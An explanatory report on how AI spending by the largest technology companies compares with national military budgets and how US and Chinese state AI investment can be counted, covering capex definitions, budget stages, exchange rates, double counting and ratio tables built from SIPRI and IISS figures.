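# AI spending compared with military budgets, and US compared with Chinese state investment in AI

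## What is being claimed, and the terms needed to check it

Spending on artificial intelligence (AI) has grown so large that commentators now measure it against national armies. A decade ago Alphabet (the parent company of Google), Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together put $31 billion a year into buildings, machines and other long-lived assets. In February 2026 their plans for the year came to about $650 billion, by the Bloomberg count that appears in Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026), and the companies have raised their plans since. Governments spend on AI too, under headings that are much harder to add up. Three claims about this money come up again and again:

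- Spending on AI is overtaking spending on defence.
- China's government invests more in AI than the US government does.
- The country that leads in AI makes the world safer, or at least itself.

Many readers met the defence comparison in Hong's (2026) *Meta plans to spend $145 billion this year, more than every military ...*, which compared Meta's spending forecast for 2026 with what each country spent on its forces in 2025 and found that only the United States, China and Russia spent more. A more careful version of the claim about China comes from analysts at Recorded Future (2025), a company that sells intelligence on security threats. They judged that Chinese government-led funding for AI "likely exceeds" what US federal and state governments invest, but added that American private investment far outstrips China's. The claim about leadership concerns how a lead in AI would affect whoever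 held it and everyone else. Budget figures cannot settle that claim, but it matters here because people use it to justify the budgets.

Whether the two claims about money hold depends to a surprising degree on how the money is counted. The small examples below are invented, and each real figure is given with its source.

### Spent or raised, one year or several

Capital expenditure, or capex, is what a company spends in a period on long-lived assets such as data centres, servers and chips. Private AI investment is the money AI companies raise from investors. Suppose a start-up raises $10 billion and agrees to pay $6 billion of it to a cloud company, which then spends $5 billion on a data centre to serve the start-up. Private AI investment is $10 billion and capex is $5 billion. Adding them to get "$15 billion of AI spending" counts some of the money twice, because the start-up's payments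 to the cloud company pay for the data centre.

Capex also differs from a company's expenses. If the cloud company buys $5 billion of servers that should last five years, its capex this year is $5 billion, but it records only $1 billion a year as an expense, in the form of depreciation. For Meta in 2026, Hong gives up to $145 billion of capex and up to $169 billion of total expenses. Adding these to get $314 billion would count part of the hardware spending twice, because total expenses include depreciation.

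Multi-year totals cause cruder mistakes. If a company spends $100 billion a year for three years, its "$300 billion plan" is one and a half times a military budget of $200 billion a year, but its annual spending is half that budget. *Google, SpaceX, Microsoft, and Amazon Are About to Spend ‘Twice the Entire ...’* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) compares three years of capex by the hyperscalers (companies that run computing facilities on the largest scale) with a single year of US defence spending, and says so in its text. Spending twice the annual defence budget over three years averages two thirds of that budget per year.

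A yearly spending figure leaves out what the spender already owns. In its *Frequently asked questions*, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), the usual source for military budget statistics, gives the example of Russia after 1991, when military spending collapsed but the Soviet nuclear arsenal remained.

### Promised money and paid money

Money in the US federal budget goes through several stages, each with its own total. The administration makes a request. Congress grants budget authority, usually in an appropriation, and may grant more or less than requested. An agency then takes on an obligation, which is the Congressional Budget Office's (CBO's) term for a legally binding commitment such as a contract. When the government pays the bill, the payment is an outlay, which is closest to what "spending" means in ordinary speech.

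An administration might request $10 billion for AI research, Congress might appropriate $6 billion, the agency might sign contracts for $5 billion before the year ends, and the contractors might receive $2 billion. A writer can make the programme look large by quoting the request or small by quoting the payments, and either figure would be real.

The gap between budget authority and outlays is large. The White House's *Budget Concepts* (2026) puts proposed new budget authority for 2027 at $8,346 billion, of which $1,820 billion, or 22 per cent, would be spent only in later years. Procurement and construction spending is especially slow, because agencies generally need authority for a whole useful segment of a project at the start and pay for it as the work proceeds. Spending can be slow in wartime too. According to SIPRI's fact sheet on military spending (2026), the US defence department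 received $127 billion in supplemental appropriations for Ukraine-related support between 2022 and 2025, and had disbursed $65.1 billion by the end of 2025.

Congress can also approve certain spending outside the yearly appropriations through reconciliation, a procedure that limits Senate debate and lets a bill pass there by simple majority. If a country has an ordinary defence appropriation of $90 billion and a reconciliation law adds $30 billion for use over several years, its defence budget can be reported as either $90 billion or $120 billion. The larger figure includes money meant for more than one year.

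US budget officials record a federal loan at its expected lifetime cost to the government. If Washington lends $1 billion to a chip factory and expects to lose $100 million in today's money, the budget shows a cost of $100 million. Comparing that figure with the face value of an identical Chinese state loan would make the Chinese loan look ten times as large.

Headline figures for China's government guidance funds can be misleading in the same way. Officials start these investment funds with state money to attract other capital. For example, a province might announce a fund of 100 billion yuan, with 25 billion committed by the province and 20 billion by outside investors. After three years, the managers might have put 15 billion into companies, including 3 billion into AI companies. The state would then have committed a quarter of the headline figure, and 3 per cent of it would have reached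 AI companies.

This is only a slight exaggeration. *Chinese Government Guidance Funds*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), counted 1,741 funds by early 2020, with a combined target of 11 trillion yuan, of which they had raised about 4.76 trillion. The government sponsor commonly aims to supply 20 to 30 per cent of a fund's target, which would come to between 2.2 and 3.3 trillion yuan if every fund reached its target. These numbers are old and cover all the industries that the funds support, but it is still a mistake to read a target as a government outlay.

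### Prices and currencies

Whether a military budget has grown, and by how much, depends on the measure. Suppose a budget rises from $100 billion to $105 billion while prices rise by 3 per cent. Nominal growth, measured in each year's dollars, is 5 per cent, and real growth, after inflation, is about 2 per cent. If the economy grows from $5,000 billion to $5,350 billion over the same period, the budget falls from 2.00 to 1.96 per cent of gross domestic product (GDP). SIPRI estimates that China's military spending rose by 7.4 per cent in real terms in 2025 but stayed at 1.7 per cent of GDP.

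SIPRI's total for world military spending in 2025 is $2.9 trillion at current prices and $2.77 trillion at constant prices, according to Databoks, an Indonesian data service. Constant prices are used to measure growth over time, and current prices to compare countries within a year. A comparison that takes one number from each series is unreliable.

Companies report capex in nominal dollars, so part of a fast rise may come from higher prices. Dagens PS's *Sju techbolag investerar nästan dubbelt så mycket som hela EU:s försvarsbudget*, a Swedish article comparing seven technology companies' investment with the EU's defence budget, attributes Amazon's higher forecast for 2026 mainly to more expensive memory chips. Higher chip prices raise the capex total without adding computing power. Nominal capex growth therefore can't be compared directly with SIPRI's growth rates for military spending,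 which are adjusted for inflation.

Exchange rates matter most for China. Suppose a dollar costs 8 crowns on the currency market, and a programmer who earns $100,000 in the United States would earn 400,000 crowns in the country that uses them. That salary is $50,000 at the market rate. Converting at purchasing power parity (PPP) corrects for differences in local prices. Since 400,000 crowns buy the same work as $100,000 does in the United States, a dollar is worth 4 crowns at PPP, and a research budget of 8 billion crowns becomes $2 billion instead of $1 billion. (Real PPP rates are based on a wide basket of goods and services, not on one salary.) The $2 billion figure is fairer if the budget pays programmers, but the same budget would buy only $1 billion worth of imported chips at world prices.

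For the developing and transition countries with data for 2014, SIPRI found that switching from market exchange rates to PPP raised measured military spending by a median factor of 2.13. SIPRI still uses market rates because PPP rates mostly reflect civilian purchases, whereas armies buy cheap conscript labour and expensive advanced weapons. AI budgets raise the same difficulty, because a general PPP rate becomes a worse guide to what the money buys as more of it goes on internationally traded hardware.

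### Why hardware takes most of the money, and who pays for it

Developers train a large AI model by running many calculations on thousands of specialised chips at once, and every later use of the model needs more computing. Copying a finished program costs almost nothing, but each additional user takes up time on a machine that somebody had to buy, house, power and cool. The machines also age quickly and need replacing. Direct evidence on hardware's share of spending is limited. According to *Inside the Infrastructure Behind the AI Boom*, from the investment newsletter Money & Markets, most capital spending by hyperscalers goes on graphics processors and custom chips, but it gives no breakdown. Klein (2026), in *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom*, provides better evidence from national accounts. US business investment in computers, telecoms equipment and data-centre shells reached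 2.5 per cent of GDP in the third quarter of 2026, against an average of 1.3 per cent from 2009 to 2024, while investment in software stayed on its old trend. His figures cover all business computing, but the timing and the contrast with software are consistent with an AI boom made up mostly of spending on equipment.

In the United States, private companies pay for this because they have large revenues and access to investors, and expect to sell the results to customers. Direct federal spending is small by comparison. *Innovation Lightbulb*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), compares roughly $3.3 billion of federal non-defence AI research in fiscal year 2025 with more than $109 billion of private investment in 2024. The years differ and defence is excluded, but neither is likely to explain a gap of that size. Chinese technology companies such as Alibaba and Tencent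 also spend heavily, but China Banking News' *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance* lists three other sources of funding: the state budget, a state-dominated banking system, and equity markets together with state-backed venture funds. A government that steers credit and investment funds towards chosen industries can give AI considerable support without listing it as AI spending in its budget, which is why the Chinese total is so hard to establish.

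### Five questions for any spending comparison

1. Who spends? Lists of companies vary. Axios reports about $650 billion of capex in 2026 for four companies, and Money & Markets gives nearly the same total for five, with Oracle added. If the list gets longer between one year and the next, part of the growth comes from the list. On the government side, the comparison has to make clear whether it includes states and provinces, state-owned firms and outside investors in public funds.

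2. On what? Mishra, Clark and Perrault (2020), in *Measurement in AI Policy*, reported from a Stanford workshop that the choice of a definition of AI changes estimates of both public and private investment. Capex is not all AI either, since Meta's also supports its existing business. Military expenditure, as SIPRI defines it, includes salaries and pensions, and equipment with its research generally makes up no more than a third. A comparison of capex with a whole defence budget therefore sets purchases of machines against a sum that consists largely of pay and running costs.

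3. In which year? The US fiscal year 2027 began on 1 October 2026, and Oracle's financial year ends in May. SIPRI's *Sources and methods* explains that its figures follow calendar years except for the United States. A few months' difference hardly matters for a slow-moving army budget, but it can matter a lot for capex that doubles in a year.

4. In what status? The number may be a forecast, a request, an appropriation or money already paid. Dagens PS points out that its own table sets company forecasts for 2026 against military results for 2025. Forecasts miss in both directions. Meta expected to spend at most $65 billion in 2025 and spent $72.2 billion. Its range for 2026 starts at $125 billion, which is still above Germany's $114 billion in 2025, so Hong's ranking survives at the low end. Military "results" can be provisional too, because SIPRI's figures for the latest years are often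 adopted budgets that it later revises.

5. Converted how? The comparison should give the exchange rate and the price basis, and use the same ones on both sides. SIPRI's finding that the United States spent 2.8 times as much on its military as China in 2025 holds at market rates, and a PPP conversion would narrow the ratio. Currency movements can also reorder a ranking of companies and countries. Meta reports in dollars and Germany budgets in euros, so a weaker dollar lifts Germany's place without a single additional tank.

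## Adding up AI spending

The four largest hyperscalers expect to spend $720–740 billion on capex in 2026. The total for a list of nine companies that year is $957 billion, and the AI part of the four companies' capex is about $550 billion. All three figures can be correct because they cover different companies and different kinds of spending.

### Money raised by AI companies

Totals of private AI investment are usually the smallest. CSIS's figure for the United States in 2024, for example, is more than $109 billion. These totals leave out the large sums that established companies spend from their own revenue. Amazon alone spent $77.7 billion on capex in 2024, according to the cash-flow figures published with its annual results (Amazon 2026), and none of that counts as money raised by an AI company.

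Investment in AI developers includes some corporate money. When Amazon buys a stake in an AI developer, the purchase counts as investment in that developer, not as part of Amazon's capex. In its second-quarter results, Amazon (2026) reported spending $39.8 billion on acquisitions and stakes in unlisted companies combined in the first half of the year, up from $1.7 billion in the first half of 2025. These figures aren't limited to AI, so they give only a rough indication of how fast such investment has grown.

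### The four largest hyperscalers

Capex figures are firmer, because listed companies report them every quarter. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) put the combined capex of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta at more than $210 billion for the third quarter of 2026, or 84 per cent of what they spent in all of 2024. That makes the 2024 total about $250 billion. Silicon Canals gives about $410 billion for 2025. By the end of October, the companies' forecasts to investors for 2026 added up to $720–740 billion. If those forecasts hold, their capex will have almost tripled in two years.

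Amazon's share of this rose from $77.7 billion in 2024 to $128.3 billion in 2025, and Meta spent $72.2 billion in 2025. Alphabet and Microsoft spent the remaining roughly $210 billion of the 2025 total, and their combined guidance for 2026 is $365–375 billion.

The latest quarter allows a fuller comparison by company. Finance.ua, a Ukrainian site relaying Financial Times figures, gives totals for the third quarter of both years. For 2025, Amazon's figure comes from CRN's *Amazon Q3 Results*, Alphabet's and Meta's are calculated from the growth rates Fitzgerald reports, and Microsoft's is the total minus the other three.

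| Capex, $ billion | Q3 2025 | Q3 2026 | 2026 guidance, start of year | 2026 guidance, October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 34.2 | 75.8 | 200 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 24.0 | 51.4 | 175–185 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | about 35 | 45.2 | 140 or more (Fitzgerald's estimate) | 170 |
| Meta | 19.4 | 34.9 | 115–135 | 135–145 |
| Together | 113 | 207 | 640 or more | 720–740 |

Amazon and Alphabet more than doubled their quarterly capex in a year, while Microsoft's grew by less than a third. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that the $170 billion in Microsoft's row is for calendar 2026. Microsoft's financial year starts in July, so the full-year capex in its annual report covers a period half a year out of step with the other three companies' figures.

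The total can also hide changes in individual companies' forecasts. An earlier set of forecasts, which Silicon Canals lists, had a midpoint of $725 billion, close to the October midpoint of $730 billion. Between the two, Amazon's forecast rose by $20 billion and Microsoft's fell by about the same amount.

### Three figures for one quarter at Amazon

Reports differ on how much Amazon spent between July and September 2026. Finance.ua gives a figure of $75.8 billion. *Amazon sinks as AI spending eclipses fastest cloud growth in five years* (2026) gives $77.26 billion, from the data company LSEG, and Fitzgerald gives $78.73 billion.

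Amazon's capex depends on how three lines in its cash-flow statement are combined. In the second quarter of 2026, Amazon reported $54.2 billion in purchases of property and equipment and $1.1 billion in proceeds from property sales and incentives. A supplement to the statement lists another $0.6 billion of property acquired under finance leases, which accountants treat much like purchases on credit. Capex for that quarter was therefore $53.1 billion after subtracting the proceeds, $54.2 billion before subtracting them, or $54.8 billion with finance leases added to the purchases.

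The net figure for the third quarter can be worked out from twelve-month totals. Amazon (2026), in its third-quarter results, gave operating cash flow of $168.3 billion for the twelve months to September and free cash flow of minus $42.4 billion. Free cash flow is operating cash flow minus net capex, so net capex over those twelve months was $210.7 billion. Over the twelve months to June it was $169.0 billion. Moving the window forward by three months adds the third quarter of 2026 and drops the third quarter of 2025, when Amazon spent $34.2 billion:

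$210.7 billion − $169.0 billion + $34.2 billion = $75.9 billion

This matches the lowest of the three published figures, allowing for rounding. The middle figure, $77 billion, fits purchases before proceeds are subtracted, and Asianet Newsable's *AMZN Stock Drops 7% As AI Spending Soars Past Expectations* describes it as spending on property and equipment. The gap between the two figures implies proceeds of about $1.4 billion. Fitzgerald reminds his readers to include finance leases, which would have to total about $1.5 billion to explain his figure of $78.73 billion. His growth rate also suggests that he included them, since a rise of 44 per cent to that figure implies a starting point close to $54.8 billion, the second-quarter figure with finance leases.

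The choice of Amazon figure barely affects the four-company total. The other three companies spent about $131.5 billion in the quarter, so the total is $207.4 billion, $208.7 billion or $210.2 billion. That accounts for the difference between the Financial Times' $207 billion and Fitzgerald's "over $210 billion".

Growth rates depend even more on how capex is defined. Amazon's capex for 2025 was $128.3 billion net of proceeds, $131.8 billion before proceeds and $134.7 billion with finance leases. The forecast of $220 billion for 2026 is 71 per cent higher than the first figure and 63 per cent higher than the last. The net figure is probably the right comparison, since the guidance is for cash capex and the Associated Press report *Amazon delivers disappointing 3Q results and offers cautious outlook for holiday period*, carried by Boston 25 News, compares it with $128 billion.

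A larger adjustment in the same accounts, which attracts much less attention, is for property and equipment that Amazon has acquired but not yet paid for. The value of these unpaid purchases rose by $20.6 billion in the first half of 2026. Cash capex for the period was $98.4 billion, so Amazon acquired about a fifth more than it paid for. Payment of those bills may explain some of the third quarter's jump, which exceeded analysts' estimates by about $20 billion.

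The timing of payments also affects the annual forecast. Amazon's net capex for the first nine months was about $172 billion. To finish the year at the forecast $220 billion, it would have to spend only $48 billion in the fourth quarter, over a third less than in the third quarter. That forecast looks low unless Amazon's third-quarter payments were unusually high. Alphabet's spending would have to rise from $51 billion in the third quarter to between $63 billion and $73 billion in the fourth, and Meta's from $35 billion to at least $49 billion. The four companies had already spent more than $515 billion by the end of September, so about 70 per cent of the 2026 figure is money paid and the rest is a forecast.

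### Longer lists of companies

Four companies are a convenient group, but they are no longer the only ones spending on this scale. AktienCheck's *Die 730-Milliarden-Dollar-Schlacht* (2026), a German investors' guide to the sector, adds four more:

- Oracle, $92.5 billion
- SpaceX, which develops the Grok models and is building the Colossus data centres in Tennessee, $85.6 billion
- CoreWeave, a younger cloud company built around AI, $38 billion
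- Nebius, a smaller company of the same kind, $27 billion

The eight companies' spending comes to about $973 billion if each of the big four spends the midpoint of its guidance. This isn't strictly a 2026 total, because Oracle's part runs to May 2027.

SpaceX's figure combines $48.1 billion of actual spending over nine months with a forecast of $35–40 billion for the fourth quarter. AktienCheck uses the middle of the range. Finance.ua gives $88.1 billion for the same year, which is the total at the top of the range. A reader who saw both figures might think SpaceX had raised its planned spending.

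The market-research firm TrendForce expects a different list of nine companies to spend $957 billion in 2026, up 106 per cent on the year before, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. Five are American (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) and four are Chinese (ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu). The total is close to AktienCheck's only by coincidence, because TrendForce leaves out SpaceX, CoreWeave and Nebius, while AktienCheck leaves out Chinese companies. Combining the lists gives about $1.1 trillion for twelve companies. This total may count some servers twice, where one company leases capacity from another and both record it as capex.

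Subtracting the big four's spending from TrendForce's total does not give a reliable figure for Oracle and the Chinese companies. A rise of 106 per cent to $957 billion in 2026 implies a 2025 total of about $465 billion. Subtracting the $410 billion that the big four spent in 2025 leaves only $55 billion for the other five companies. The same subtraction for 2026 leaves about $227 billion, and five large companies are unlikely to quadruple their capex in one year. TrendForce more probably expects the big four to exceed their own guidance, or defines capex more broadly than they do.

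The widest totals are estimates of the whole AI market, such as those from the research firm Gartner. They cover AI spending by every kind of buyer, on software and consulting as well as hardware, so they include purchases by banks or hospitals that hyperscalers would not record. They can also include both the server that a cloud company buys and the fee that a customer pays to use it. Such a total measures an industry's sales, so it shouldn't replace capex in a comparison just because it is bigger.

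### How much of the capex is for AI

None of the capex totals covers only AI spending. Amazon's $220 billion goes mostly on AI but includes robots and satellites, according to the Associated Press report. A breakdown by type of asset doesn't separate out AI spending either. Alphabet told investors that about 65 per cent of its third-quarter spending on technical infrastructure went on servers and networking equipment and 35 per cent on data centres, but a data centre can serve ordinary web searches as well as a chatbot.

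The usual shortcut is to use an estimate from CreditSights, a credit-research firm. According to Silicon Canals, the firm estimates that roughly 75 per cent of the hyperscalers' combined capex in 2026 will fund AI infrastructure, including graphics processors, servers and data centres. Applying that share to guidance of $720–740 billion gives $540–555 billion for AI infrastructure. The share is for the group as a whole and may not hold for any one company.

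Two rough checks on the 75 per cent AI share disagree. Fitzgerald puts the capex of Amazon's cloud division at $51.1 billion in the third quarter, about 65 per cent of his total for the company. (He gives the share as 73 per cent, which doesn't follow from his figures.) The cloud division also serves non-AI customers, so 75 per cent is probably too high for Amazon unless its other divisions buy a lot of AI hardware. For the four companies together, though, 75 per cent may be too low. It implies about $180 billion of capex unrelated to AI in 2026, nearly three-quarters of their entire capex in 2024, when AI was already a large part of it. Spending on ordinary cloud services and warehouses would have had to grow sharply in those two years.

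Any AI share of capex between 65 and 85 per cent seems defensible, which puts AI capex at the four companies between about $475 billion and $620 billion. That range is far wider than the range in their guidance. Claims about "AI spending" based on total capex are therefore overstated, but nobody outside the companies can determine by how much.

### One dollar, counted four times

Suppose an investor puts one dollar into an AI company. The company spends 20 cents on salaries and pays the other 80 cents to a cloud provider for computing. Of that, 20 cents cover the cloud provider's electricity, staff and profit, and it invests the other 60 cents in a new data centre. It pays 40 of those 60 cents to a chip maker.

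The same money now appears in four statistics: $1.00 in the funding round, $0.80 in cloud revenue, $0.60 in capex and $0.40 in chip sales. Adding them up gives $2.80 of AI spending, although the investor supplied only $1.00. In practice, a cloud provider often builds first and collects its fees over several years, so the entries fall in different years and the repetition is harder to notice.

The chain becomes a loop when the investor is also the supplier. Amazon owns part of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and runs models on Amazon's servers. If Amazon buys new shares in Anthropic and Anthropic spends the money on Amazon's cloud services, the cash returns to Amazon as revenue, which it can spend on more servers. Amazon also booked pre-tax gains of $9.5 billion on its investments in Anthropic in the third quarter of 2025, but these gains reflected a change in the value of its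 stake, not money spent on AI.

Large technology companies also buy from one another. Amazon's third-quarter results list new cloud agreements with Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Oracle. Meta's payments under its agreement are an expense for Meta and revenue for Amazon, while the machines Meta uses are in Amazon's capex. Alphabet sells systems built on its own AI chips, and paying for the inventory reduced its third-quarter cash flow. Chips held for sale are not part of Alphabet's capex, but they can become part of the buyer's, in which case adding chip sales to total capex counts them twice instead of once.

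Adding borrowing to capex can also count the same spending twice. Finance.ua reports that Alphabet, Amazon and Meta together had free cash flow of minus $45.2 billion in the third quarter of 2026, against plus $36.4 billion a year earlier. Their operations no longer bring in enough to cover their capex, so they are raising money from investors. Amazon took on $67.0 billion of long-term debt in the first half of 2026, compared with $0.7 billion in the first half of 2025. Alphabet has planned to sell $85 billion of securities, and Meta $95 billion with the support of the chip makers Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom. Where the proceeds pay for data centres, the spending is already in the capex figures, or will be when the companies build them, though headlines about the sales can read like announcements of new AI spending.

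The solution is to count spending at only one point in the chain. Capex is the best choice for a comparison with military budgets because companies report it regularly and it covers purchases of equipment and buildings, much as part of a defence budget does.

### What capex leaves out

Even a careful capex total misses some of the cost of AI, most obviously pay, because companies normally record researchers' salaries as expenses. They do the same with the electricity that runs the machines. These costs are hard to add back because companies report them together with other expenses. Amazon's "technology and infrastructure" expenses, for example, came to $33.2 billion in the second quarter of 2026, but that figure combines engineers' pay with the running costs and depreciation of data centres.

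Capex figures can also leave out leased capacity, and companies differ in how they treat it. Amazon acquired $13.9 billion of assets under operating leases, which are ordinary rentals, in the first half of 2026. None of the three capex figures above includes these leases, and some will be for property unrelated to AI. Microsoft seems to include at least some leased capacity in its capex, as it cut its 2026 capex guidance from $175 billion to $170 billion after outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity.

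Other investors are funding most of the construction of some data centres for Meta. Fitzgerald describes projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion. Meta has committed to invest 20 per cent of that, or about $8 billion, and will rent the buildings once they are ready, starting in 2028 and 2029. The other $33 billion or so does not appear in Meta's capex, and Fitzgerald is unsure whether Meta's own share will.

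The largest sums that capex leaves out are purchase commitments, which are contracts to buy goods or services in the future. At the end of September 2026 Alphabet had $924 billion of them, and another $152 billion in leases that had not yet begun and other obligations. The $924 billion is more than four times Alphabet's expected capex for 2026, and more than the 2026 capex of all four companies together. But it covers several years, and only part of it will become capex, because Alphabet's agreements also cover energy and inventory. That part will be included in the capex of later years, so adding commitments to this year's capex and then counting next year's capex as well would count the same servers twice.

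## How AI spending compares with military budgets now

Meta alone will probably spend more on capex in 2026 than Germany spent on its armed forces in 2025. The four largest hyperscalers together will spend about twice as much as China's military did and about three-quarters as much as the American military. These ratios use the midpoints of the companies' October guidance and SIPRI's figures for 2025. Some of them hold under almost any method, but others depend on a single choice, such as whether to treat all of a company's capex as AI spending.

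### What counts as military spending

SIPRI defines military spending broadly. It includes spending on armed forces, defence ministries, other agencies that work on defence projects, military space activities, and paramilitary forces trained and equipped for military operations. This covers pay, pensions, operations, weapons, research and aid to other countries' forces, which SIPRI counts as the donor's spending. The definition excludes civil defence, veterans' benefits and the destruction of old weapons. For aid to Ukraine, SIPRI (2026) includes what a donor pays to replace equipment it has given away, but not the value of the donated stock.

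The International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a London think tank, publishes alternative figures. Its US total below comes from GZERO Media's *US defense spending vs. the world*, and the others come from *Global defence spending continues to grow amid geopolitical uncertainty*, by IISS analysts McGerty and Dewey (2026).

| Military spending, 2025 | SIPRI, $ billion | Real change on 2024 | Share of GDP | IISS, $ billion |
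|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 2,887 | +2.9% | 2.5% | 2,630 |
| United States | 954 | −7.5% | 3.1% | 921 (fiscal year) |
| China | 336 (estimate) | +7.4% | 1.7% | 251 (baseline budget) |
| Russia | 190 (estimate) | +5.9% | 7.5% | 186 |
| Germany | 114 | +24% | 2.3% | 107 |

SIPRI's world total is $257 billion higher than the IISS total. If the IISS total is the sum of the institute's published national figures, three countries account for about $158 billion of the gap: China for $85 billion, Ukraine for $40 billion and the United States for $33 billion.

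SIPRI's broad definition probably explains part of the gap between the SIPRI and IISS figures for the US. For example, SIPRI includes $3.8 billion of military aid to Israel, most of which came from the State Department's budget. The difference hardly matters for a comparison with AI, because the four companies' capex is 77 per cent of SIPRI's US figure and 79 per cent of the IISS one.

The Pentagon's budget is larger than either. 24/7 Wall St. puts the enacted budget for fiscal 2026 at roughly $1.01 trillion, though that figure is for a later year and measures budget authority, not outlays.

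The choice of year affects the comparison more than the choice of institute, because US military spending was low in 2025. Congress approved no new supplementary money for Ukraine that year, and SIPRI counts such aid as American spending. US spending fell 7.5 per cent in real terms, which implies a 2024 total of about $1,030 billion in 2025 prices. The four companies' capex would be 71 per cent of that. *Global Military Spending Nears $3 Trillion In 2025*, an article on the SIPRI data in the Cypriot newspaper Politis, reports that researchers think the decline is likely to be temporary.

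### Why China's total is an estimate

SIPRI defines military spending by its purpose, whichever ministry pays. When a government funds paramilitary police, soldiers' pensions or weapons research outside its defence budget, SIPRI's researchers have to find or estimate those amounts. For China the additions are large. SIPRI's total of $336 billion is a third higher than the IISS figure of 1.81 trillion yuan ($251 billion), which covers the baseline defence budget and is the nearest guide to the official one. Exchange rates can't explain the difference, because the IISS conversion implies 7.2 yuan to the dollar and SIPRI would have had to use about 5.4 to reach its total from the same budget.

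Russia's figure is an estimate because about 79 per cent of its national defence budget for 2025 was classified, up from 73 per cent the year before.

### The ratios

The table below divides AI spending in 2026 by military spending in 2025. Meta and Amazon are the smallest and largest spenders among the four hyperscalers, and the nine-company row uses TrendForce's October forecast. In the last row, worldwide data-centre capex stands in for all AI spending, because market-wide AI totals mix hardware with software and fees. Some of that capex goes to data centres that have nothing to do with AI. The research firm Dell'Oro put it at $726 billion in 2025, with growth of more than 50 per cent expected in 2026, according to Network World's *Hyperscaler backlogs show growing demand for AI infrastructure* (2026). Growth of exactly 50 per cent gives $1,089 billion.

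| AI measure, 2026 | $ billion | Germany | China | United States | World |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 140 | 1.2 | 0.42 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Amazon | 220 | 1.9 | 0.65 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| Four companies, all capex | 730 | 6.4 | 2.2 | 0.77 | 0.25 |
| Four companies, 75% AI share | 548 | 4.8 | 1.6 | 0.57 | 0.19 |
| Nine companies, all capex | 957 | 8.4 | 2.8 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| All data-centre capex | 1,089 | 9.6 | 3.2 | 1.1 | 0.38 |

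Every spending figure in the table exceeds Germany's military budget, and every figure covering four or more companies exceeds China's. Only the data-centre total clearly exceeds the US military budget, and no figure reaches two-fifths of world military spending.

The nine companies and the US military spend about the same amount, but this comparison depends on a forecast that keeps changing. In May, TrendForce's *North American AI Data Center Expansion Drives 2026 CapEx of Top Nine* (2026) put the nine companies' capex at $830 billion, which would have made the ratio 0.87. By October the forecast was $957 billion. In December TrendForce lowered its estimate for 2027 to about $1.46 trillion, an increase of about 55 per cent over 2026, according to UDN's *研調：美國晶片管制、資料中心建置變數 AI 供應鏈成長動能承壓*, a Taiwanese news report. That works out to about $940 billion for 2026 and a ratio of 0.99. Four of the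 nine companies are Chinese, so these figures don't show that American technology companies outspend the American military.

The uncertainty about the AI share matters less. If AI accounts for 65 to 85 per cent of capex, the four companies' AI spending is 1.4 to 1.8 times China's military spending and 0.50 to 0.65 times America's. There is some reason to favour the upper half of the range. *Financing the AI Supercycle*, published by the bank MUFG in December 2025, also estimated the share at 75 per cent, but for five companies whose 2026 capex it put at $602 billion, which left about $150 billion for everything other than AI. The four largest companies alone now expect to spend $730 billion. If all the growth since then has gone into AI, their AI share is nearer 80 per cent.

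Comparing 2026 capex with 2025 military budgets also makes AI spending look relatively larger, because most military budgets are rising too. China plans a 7 per cent increase in 2026, according to GZERO Media. That would raise SIPRI's estimate of its spending to about $360 billion, and the four companies' capex would still be twice as much. Their capex is 72 per cent of the Pentagon's enacted budget for fiscal 2026.

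The gap between Germany and Meta is much smaller. GZERO Media expects Germany to spend $127 billion on its military in 2026, while the low end of Meta's guidance is $135 billion. But SIPRI's total for Germany was 6 or 7 per cent higher than the IISS's in 2025, so if GZERO's figure follows the IISS definition, the SIPRI equivalent would also be about $135 billion. Meta may therefore be only slightly ahead on same-year figures.

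The result for China is most sensitive to currency conversion. Applying the median purchasing power parity (PPP) correction for developing and transition countries, a factor of 2.13, would raise Chinese military spending to about $716 billion. The four companies' total capex would then be about equal to it, and their AI spending would be about a quarter below it. The companies' spending needs no matching correction because they buy most of their chips on a world market. A general PPP rate probably overstates how much advanced weaponry China's military can buy, so the real ratio should lie between the market-rate and PPP results. The four American companies outspend China's military at market exchange rates, but it is doubtful that they do after adjusting for what the money buys.

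### Three published comparisons

Hong's ranking puts Meta behind only three countries' militaries. This is correct for Meta's total capex but less well supported for its AI spending, because the article says only that AI will be a "significant portion" of the total. Even if capex reaches $145 billion, AI would have to make up 79 per cent of it to match Germany's military spending in 2025. At 75 per cent, Meta's AI spending would be $109 billion, below Germany's military spending but above India's $92 billion.

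The ranking also depends on money that Meta had not yet spent. Its capital expenditure for the first nine months of 2026 was $85.8 billion, according to Fitzgerald, less than the $89.0 billion Britain spent on its military in 2025.

The second comparison, from Dagens PS, covers more companies. It found that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle, SpaceX and Apple would invest about $900 billion in 2026, nearly twice the $460.6 billion that the EU's 27 members spent on defence in 2025. The $900 billion adds up the top ends of the forecasts. Using the bottom ends gives about $865 billion, which lowers the ratio only from 1.95 to 1.88. The figure for SpaceX, an analyst's estimate of just over $45 billion, was far too low, as the company went on to spend more than that in nine months.

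Its bolder closing claim is that the seven companies invest more capital in *AI* than the EU spends on defence. This is true if AI accounts for at least 51 per cent of their capex. The share was 83 per cent at SpaceX in the first half of the year. If it were 75 per cent for the whole group, their AI spending would be about 1.5 times the EU's defence spending. European defence budgets are growing quickly, but after another rise of 14 per cent, SIPRI's figure for Europe as a whole in 2025, AI spending at that share would still be about 30 per cent higher.

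Choosing the EU for the comparison affects the result more, because the EU excludes Britain, Norway and Turkey. The European members of NATO spent $559 billion in 2025, and using their total instead would reduce the headline ratio from nearly 2 to 1.6. SIPRI's total for Europe, which includes Russia and Ukraine, is $864 billion, almost equal to the seven companies' spending.

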